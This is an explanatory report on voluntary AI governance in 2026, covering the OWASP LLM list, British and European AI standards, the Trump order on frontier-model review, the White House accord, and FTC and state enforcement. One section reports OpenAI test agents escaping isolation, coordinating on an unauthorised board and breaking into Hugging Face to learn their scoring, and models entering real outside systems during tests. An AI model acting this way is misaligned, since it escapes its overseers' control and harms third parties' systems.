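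The list deliberately covers only models that work as one component of an application. For models that can use tools, remember earlier sessions and act on their own, the project leads direct readers to a separate OWASP list for AI agents. In September OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard. None of the ten entries covers a model that works as intended but helps its user build a weapon, or a hiring tool that discriminates. A company could therefore address all ten risks and still sell a dangerous product. Nobody certifies that a company has addressed them. DCOD reports 10,000 downloads in the first two days, which shows that security staff want the list but does not show how they use it.

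### From a British draft to a European standard

In Britain, by contrast, officials prepared a complete text before a committee of outside experts took charge of it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted the public on a draft in the summer of 2024 and published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on January 31, 2025. The code draws on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued with foreign partners in 2023.

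The code's thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers and the organisations that run AI systems should, among other things, train staff to recognise threats, keep track of their models and data, check their suppliers, test systems before release and issue security updates. When they retire a system, they should dispose of its data and model safely.

The department intended from the start to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications. ETSI's members, many of them companies, pay annual fees and send employees to its committees, so the cost of maintaining the code moved from British taxpayers to those members. ETSI's committee on securing AI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025, less than three months after the British code appeared. By January 2026 it had become a full European Standard, which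 requires approval by national standards bodies. The British government promised to update its code to match ETSI's text.

Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a European Standard in 2020. In 2024 Britain made three of the code's thirteen points compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. The AI code has also been published and turned into a European Standard, but no British law yet requires companies to follow it.

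ETSI's standards are free, so a small firm can read the whole text, but ETSI does not inspect the companies that use them. Its AI code covers only cyber security. A company that follows it should be better protected against people stealing or tampering with its model, but the code does not address whether the model treats people fairly. It also excludes systems that academics build purely for research and never deploy.

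The British text probably moved quickly because salaried officials had already written it and settled many disagreements during the consultation. ETSI's experts could spend their time improving the draft. They also had less to fight over than the committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act, because following their text gives a company no special protection under that law.

### Why Europe's AI Act standards are late

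Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Its standards are voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU AI Act. But if a company follows a standard that the European Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers.

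| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC say they will miss the August 2025 date |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard that the Commission requested |
| October 2026 | The first standard takes legal effect |

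Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* gives the original date as August 2025 and reports the two bodies' explanation that the work had to reflect current technology and reach a consensus. The committee also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, because the European Commission rejected it as a way of meeting the Act's quality management rules. One reason was that the standard covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

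The drafts the committee did write needed a lot of revision. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed them all and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission found enough wrong with the cyber security draft that its authors began a comprehensive rewrite.

The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that Commission representatives told a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Around 200 people had registered for that meeting. The shortage was apparently of people able and willing to write, since the newsletter says of the draft on datasets, "More contributions needed."

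Even willing experts can take a long time to agree. In December 2025 the group working on risk management was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. If each request took 15 minutes to discuss, 400 of them would take 100 hours, or 25 weeks for a group that meets four hours a week. A full-time staff could discuss them in less than three weeks, but the people who made the requests would still have to agree.

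### The small drafting group

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies' technical boards tried to speed up the work in October 2025 by asking JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before a public consultation, called an enquiry. If national members approved a draft at that stage, the bodies would publish it without the usual final vote.

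Several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an analysis by the law firm CMS. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects experts find hardest to agree on.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. This is a fair reply to objections that the drafters accept before the enquiry begins, but a weaker one to later objections, because when the bodies skip the final vote, they hold any enquiry comments over until the next version of the standard. If an expert finds a serious flaw during the enquiry, companies may rely on the flawed standard until then.

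The emergency also narrowed the committee's work. Two weeks earlier, the boards had postponed new projects that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request, even though they accepted that some met a market need (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)). The risk management group set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish its main text sooner. The catalogue might have been more useful than the main text to a company trying to work out what could go wrong with its system.

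The decision also led the main international committee on AI standards to pause its parallel work with the European committee, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that strongly criticised the fast track. The two committees had been developing some texts together, so the pause risked worsening the shortage of expertise.

### One standard in force

The first standard to take effect under the Act covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the Act's quality management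 requirements. This standard is not good evidence for the fast track, however, because the draft was about to go out for public comment when the boards made their decision.

The other requested standards are further behind. The draft risk management standard that CEN and CENELEC released for public comment is dated May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)), about five months after the working group had hoped to finish it. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes the finished quality standard but shows risk management and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as still under development. With less than a month of 2026 left, the committee will almost certainly miss its second target date for most of these standards.

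In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due to start in August 2026, will now start in December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will start in August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending law gives two reasons for the delay: late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so late standards can't by themselves delay the duties again.

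### Whose hours count

*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers had the resources. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. Gornet also found that large multinationals were over-represented in the European standards bodies and had significant influence there.

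The Commission disagrees that industry dominates JTC 21. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also argues that industry should play a central role because the work needs its technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

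Both accounts can be true, because a majority of the members can do a minority of the work. If 55 of 100 experts came from outside industry and could each spare two hours a week, while the other 45 had employers who gave them eight, the 55 would contribute 110 of the 470 weekly hours, or 23 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the questionnaire does not refute Gornet's point. They also suggest that a drafting group made up of the most active experts would probably consist mostly of people from industry.

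Another difficulty is that an expert classed as "independent" may be a consultant who belongs to no company but has companies as clients. One JTC 21 member, who leads a Norwegian working group feeding into the standards, openly mentions both the standards work and the consulting in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* and urges clients to keep preparing for the Act despite its postponement. This is not improper, and people who advise companies often know best where a draft will fail in practice. But outsiders can only take such ties into account if they know about them, and most members have not written newspaper columns that would reveal them.

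The public has no list of JTC 21 members' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The minutes are not public either. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

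The Ombudsman decided the case on November 25, 2026, finding no maladministration because the Commission supervises the standards bodies and reviews their texts before approving them (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

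The shortage of time may also explain why some texts are vague. Gornet found that standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their standards general, and so largely repeated the ethical principles they were supposed to make precise. Under the Act, engineers must settle questions such as how much unfairness a hiring system may show. Many of them never expected to face such questions, and more hours of technical work cannot answer them.

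### The case for volunteers, and ways to support them

Volunteers who work in the field have practical knowledge that a permanent staff would soon lose. Someone who defends a company's chatbot against attackers every day will probably learn of a new attack before an official does. Engineers may also accept a rule more readily if people who do the same job helped write it.

Volunteers also cost a code's owner very little. Austrian Standards' *KI kann viel. Mit Standards wird sie verlässlich* (2026) reports that about 5,000 experts from more than 3,000 Austrian organisations contribute to standards on all subjects. If each gave five working days a year, which is only a guess, that would be 25,000 days, or the work of about 114 full-time employees. Their employers pay for this time, which a standards body would struggle to afford.

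Excluding people with a commercial interest would also exclude much of the knowledge needed to write the codes. Corporate Europe Observatory suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would keep out every company that makes AI systems. This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but it does not apply to publishing who employs them.

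Grants are the most common remedy. The EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in all kinds of standards work.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Chairs the group working on quality and risk management |
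| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads work on inclusiveness |

The grants seem to buy influence as well as attendance. SBS chairs the group that produced the only requested standard in force, and ANEC says its experts contributed to that text from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)). But ETUC does a lot with the smallest grant, while ECOS does little with more than twice as much, perhaps because environmental groups have more pressing standards to work on. The Commission acknowledges that all four still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

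Other grants go to individuals. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, supports European experts who work on information technology standards. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists a German fellow, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor for the quality management standard. A convenor without funding would have found it harder to make time for the work, but a single case can't show that the grant sped it up.

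A paid secretariat can relieve volunteers of administration. Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, is the secretariat for JTC 21 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025)). Secretariats usually organise meetings, circulate drafts and collect comments but leave the technical writing to members, which probably explains why having one did not prevent the delays. The French standards body, AFNOR, is using EU money to address the skills shortage with a course for current and future committee members.

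Sales of standards fund some of this work and are one reason the process is so closed. The Commission says that releasing draft material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In February 2026 the German standards body listed the draft quality management standard at prices from €149.80 while inviting the public to comment on it (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)). Public money could replace that income, but this would shift the cost from the companies that buy standards to governments.

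The Commission could also write the missing rules itself. The AI Act allows it to issue "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, which would put salaried officials in charge of the drafting, as in Britain. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no current plans to do so, although it might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

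## The 2026 White House accord

European committees are writing voluntary standards to support an existing law, but the United States has no comparable federal law for frontier models. In 2026, the Trump administration relied instead on two voluntary arrangements. In June, President Trump invited developers to let officials examine their most powerful models before release. In September, six companies signed a one-page promise to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors.

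### The June order on testing before release

The administration had mostly tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum. Its attitude changed after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, in April 2026, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

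Officials and companies then argued over how much time the government should get to examine a new model. A draft order allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The White House called off a signing in May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned the president that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

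The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask officials whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The agencies had until August 1 to design this process (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

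The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as the period before public release. Partners normally get a model before the public does, so officials may see it earlier than those reports suggested. But the period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could comply by giving officials access for a single afternoon.

The order has two larger limits. Its tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The government also gains no power to stop a release, because the order expressly bars using this process to create a mandatory licence. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government must be able to block dangerous systems.

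It is hard to establish how much developers have used the process because the tests are secret and neither the agencies nor the developers have to announce a review. The secrecy also worries people who distrust the government more than the companies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Engadget (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*) that an opaque procedure could let an administration hold back a model for political reasons. Jain had not yet seen the final text, but his concern was plausible because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company.

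### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, weeks after the order, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's own hacking evaluations. The order was meant to address this kind of danger. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluators were scoring them.

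Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies that disclosed such incidents. Some of the targets never noticed the intrusion, according to the business news site PYMNTS, so outsiders would not have known about those cases without the developers' disclosures.

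By mid-September, 73 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Outlook India, which reports these figures, suggests that self-regulation let Trump respond to these concerns without imposing a new federal regime.

### One document with two names

On September 29, 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed the accord with them. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk* shows that these are the title and subtitle of the same page. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people.

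Chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the accord. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which he founded. The White House later listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the signatory. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting but did not sign.

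Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, although both had joined the 2023 commitments and published safety frameworks. In a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves, which is true only if neither Microsoft nor Amazon counts as a major lab. No Chinese or European developer signed.

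### The four layers

The signatories promised four "layers of controls and audits", and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text of each.

**Internal controls.** Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use, in "areas like" hacking, biological threats and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement is a direct response to the summer's incidents and the closest thing in the accord to a promised result. But the companies promised "robust" controls without defining the word, so after another break-in, a company could argue that its controls had been robust and had failed in a way nobody foresaw.

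The signatories also did not agree on what to do when monitoring shows that a model is dangerous. In the earlier Seoul commitments, all six had promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks within their own limits. Nvidia joined those commitments after the 2024 summit.

Each company will "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that many developers already have safety teams, so the important word is "empower". On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises company emails in which executives asked for faster testing, which then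 went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the problem but lacked the authority to delay the work.

Under the accord, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring runs as designed without checking whether the design is good enough. Responsible Care certification had a similar weakness, because auditors did not have to find that pollution had fallen before certifying a company.

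But even a narrow audit could have caught some of the failures of summer 2026. Anthropic's tests were supposed to run in isolation, and an outsider checking this might have found the internet connection. The promise also goes beyond Anthropic's own policy, which requires an outside review only in certain circumstances.

Each company will designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and to make sure the company deals with the problems they find. This looks like an addition for most of the signatories, since only OpenAI among them scored well for having such a committee in the SaferAI study.

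A committee that hears directly from staff and auditors could learn of problems that executives would rather play down. But the companies did not say whether the committee can stop a release, or how independent its members must be of the chief executive. These omissions matter most at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board.

### What the signatories left out

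Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that a company that breaks it risks political and reputational damage. The accord sets no penalties and gives no agency the power to fine a company or block a model. It also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a company's controls are robust.

The companies also left themselves free to keep the audits private. Because the accord carries no fines, a company has little to lose from a bad audit unless outsiders learn the result. If an auditor reports only to the board, customers and officials learn nothing, and the accord depends on a few directors being willing to act on the findings.

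None of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to the government or to the organisation whose systems its model entered. This is probably the most serious omission for anyone outside the six companies, because some of the summer's targets never noticed the intrusions.

The rules on auditors are equally weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company may pick any auditor it considers independent, and the text does not exclude a firm that earns much of its income from that company. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company.

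The companies could fill some of these gaps themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", and those standards could define what counts as a robust control or an independent auditor. But the six companies are competitors and will be writing the rules for their own inspection. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

### The December deadlines

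The accord had no timetable for its first nine weeks. During that time Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On December 3 the group met all six signatories, and the White House announced a timetable. Its wording, given in a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), is firmer for some promises than for others.

| Promise | Date | Wording | Still open |
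|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | "agreed to" | Its size and its authority over other staff |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | "agreed to" | When the audit must finish and who will see it |
| Announce a process for putting technical controls in place | December 31, 2026 | "agreed to" | When the controls must work |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls | January 31, 2027 | "committed to" | What the minimum is |
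| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | "will aim to" | Whether the meeting takes place on time |

Reuters wrote "agreed", while the White House wrote "committed" and "will aim to". The promise of a board meeting is the weakest, because a company whose committee has not met by January 31 can say that it aimed to hold the meeting and has not broken its word. Yet the timetable includes no other review of whether a company is keeping the accord.

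The other promises are firmer but easy to satisfy. The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could hire one on December 31 and give it nothing to examine until spring. A company could also publish a roadmap whose final step is years away. The minimum standards are "internal", so each company may write its own, and six companies could meet the deadline with quite different standards.

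The schedule also makes the first review less useful. An auditor who starts on December 31 would have one month before the board committees are due to meet, and the standards the auditor needs might not exist until the end of that month. The committees will therefore probably base their first judgment of compliance on what the company's staff tell them.

Still, the timetable improves on the accord. Announcements of a process for controls will be public, so journalists can check on January 1 which companies have made one. The statement may also widen the auditor's job. It can be read to mean that companies will hire auditors "to monitor model safety", which is a broader task than confirming that controls operate as intended. But the phrase may apply only to the internal team, as Stan interprets it in a summary of the deadlines.

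### Compared with the 2023 commitments

All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had joined the 2023 White House commitments, but the two texts have little in common.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 | 6 |
| Checks on models | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Monitoring in training and in use |
| Outside check on a company's own controls | None | An auditor or evaluator |
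| Role for the board | None | An independent committee |
| Public reports on new models | Yes | No |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Sharing risk information with governments | Yes | No |
| Deadlines | None | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| End | When similar regulations take effect | None |

The accord does more to ensure that someone inside or near the company checks its work, and much less to inform the public. The method Wang and colleagues used to score the 2023 signatories would work badly for the accord, because a researcher might find out that a company has an auditor and a committee but could not learn what either had found.

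The accord also differs in purpose from the 2023 commitments, which were meant to ensure that products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). The accord is concerned with how models behave inside companies as well as after release, which makes sense after a summer in which models caused harm while their developers were still testing them. Government review of a model before release depends on the June order, and signing the accord does not oblige a company to take part in that review.

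One sentence in the accord is more ambitious than anything in the 2023 text. In it, the signatories call the four layers critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", whereas the 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. This wording would make it awkward for a signatory to drop its audits because Congress had failed to act, but would not prevent it.

### The case for the accord

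The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argued that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. This is a reasonable worry about government inspectors, but it seems inconsistent with the accord's requirement that each company find an outsider to do much the same job.

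The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the most developed defence. It favours combining outside scrutiny with freedom to choose the auditor, because government licensing of auditors could be slow and rigid while AI changes quickly. Auditors may find a flawed process before it harms anyone, whereas lawsuits come after the harm. If something goes wrong, records of controls and audits could help a court tell a reckless company from an unlucky one. Cato also thinks public promises give the Federal Trade Commission a basis for acting against companies that break them.

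The argument about records is strong even if nobody publishes them, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But it depends on auditors writing down bad findings, and a company that expects litigation may prefer an auditor who reports in general terms.

The signatories made more modest claims than the president. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Amodei repeated that AI carries "very real risks" and said ways of addressing them were still under discussion.

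### Objections from two directions

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. The accord does not change that race. A signatory that delays a launch to fix a fault still loses ground to the other five, and to Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers that promised nothing. An audit might show a board that a model is not ready, but the company would still lose ground by waiting.

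Cato objects from the opposite side. It worries mainly that the accord sets out the companies' duties but does not limit the government, which could use a vague promise as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes. It asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials might use tools such as export controls, which it says they have already used against Anthropic's models. Cato also points out that a new frontier developer could ignore the accord without consequence, and that smaller companies had no say in standards that may later bind them.

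Both criticisms come from the accord's vagueness, though they reflect opposite fears. If the signatories had defined robust controls and named a body to judge them, the public could expect more of the companies, and the companies would know better what the government could hold against them.

Johnson, who attended the signing, was the accord's most prominent supporter in Congress. He told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report on AI, and that consensus was hard to reach. Defenders of voluntary codes often argue similarly that technology outpaces legislation. But outdated proposals are also a reason to write new ones, as some legislators have done. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, contains many of the accord's main ideas, including internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to Crowell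 & Moring.

The accord could help or hurt that bill. Companies that have signed up to audits will find it harder to argue that compulsory ones are unworkable, but opponents of the bill can reply that the companies are already doing what it demands. The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Trump still opposes federal legislation. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around February 1, 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline.

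## How other laws can enforce a voluntary promise

The 2026 White House accord gives nobody the power to fine a company that breaks it. But a public promise is also a statement to customers and investors, and other laws govern what companies may tell them. Laws in some places also require companies to follow their own safety documents. In 2026, regulators and private plaintiffs began using several of these laws against the leading AI developers.

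### Deception law

Deception law lets a regulator act against a company for misleading the public, including about its own promises. In the United States the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which explained its test in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

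Suppose a developer tells customers that an outside evaluator tests every new model for at least 30 days before release, and then releases one after only four days of testing. The statement was false for that model, and a reasonable customer would have taken it literally. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. An investigator would need little more than the evaluator's records and the release date.

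If the developer had promised only to test its models "rigorously", it could reply that four days of testing was rigorous. The FTC could try to show that customers understood the word to mean more, but American courts often dismiss general self-praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. Many promises in AI codes are similarly vague, including xAI's statement that it "may" shut down a dangerous system.

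The FTC has limited power to enforce even an exact promise. It can act when a company's conduct doesn't match its words, but a company that openly describes a weak precaution has deceived nobody. A company can also replace a strict promise with a looser one and follow the new text from then on. The FTC may also have difficulty proving that a promise was material, since someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care how its developer guards the model's weights.

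The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of misleading users about privacy, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. A company that settles over a safety promise could therefore become legally bound by a version of that promise.

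In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the request covers some marketing materials, which the agency would need to show what customers had been told. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not an accusation. The FTC's chairman also sits on the White House's AI task force, which in Engadget's view is aimed more at promoting American industry than at regulating it.

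State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. These suits are mainly about harm to people who use ChatGPT, but Florida's argument that the company hid known dangers would apply equally well to a misleading statement about frontier risks.

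### State laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes it much easier to act on a broken promise because the state does not have to show that a company misled any customer. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The act applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

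The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could cause a catastrophe, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, after any material change, publish the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days. California has thus turned one of the Seoul commitments into law. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

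The act does not say how strict any of this must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the minimum to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first alleged breach.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The bill originally allowed up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For any company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the threat of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

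The Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for hacking risk. The group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misbehaving models that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence, so the state would have to prove both what the framework required and what the model could do.

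In a further allegation after the Hugging Face break-in in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model seemed to have met the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that threshold before development can continue.

The clearest dispute is about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays Fortune's reporting, says that OpenAI undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each a level from one to three. The Midas Project found no such levels in the published documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies any breach and says its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. But the older framework reportedly has no separate category for loss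 of control, one of the four risks in the newer one.

A court could settle this dispute more easily than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because whether OpenAI assigned the levels is a question of fact. The court would also have to decide which of the two documents the act requires OpenAI to follow. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

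New York and Illinois have passed similar acts.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Once, when a developer first qualifies | Every year |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The comparison of audits comes from WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own framework. The developer must publish a redacted summary and send the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. This would close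 one of the main gaps in the White House accord, which lets companies keep auditors' findings internal, but the requirement does not start for another year.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair where a framework is vaguely worded, but the companies write the frameworks and could make the auditor's job easier by wording them more precisely.

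California took a different approach in September 2026 with two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered firms may audit compliance with the state's AI laws. An auditor may not assess its own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair its objectivity, and its report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

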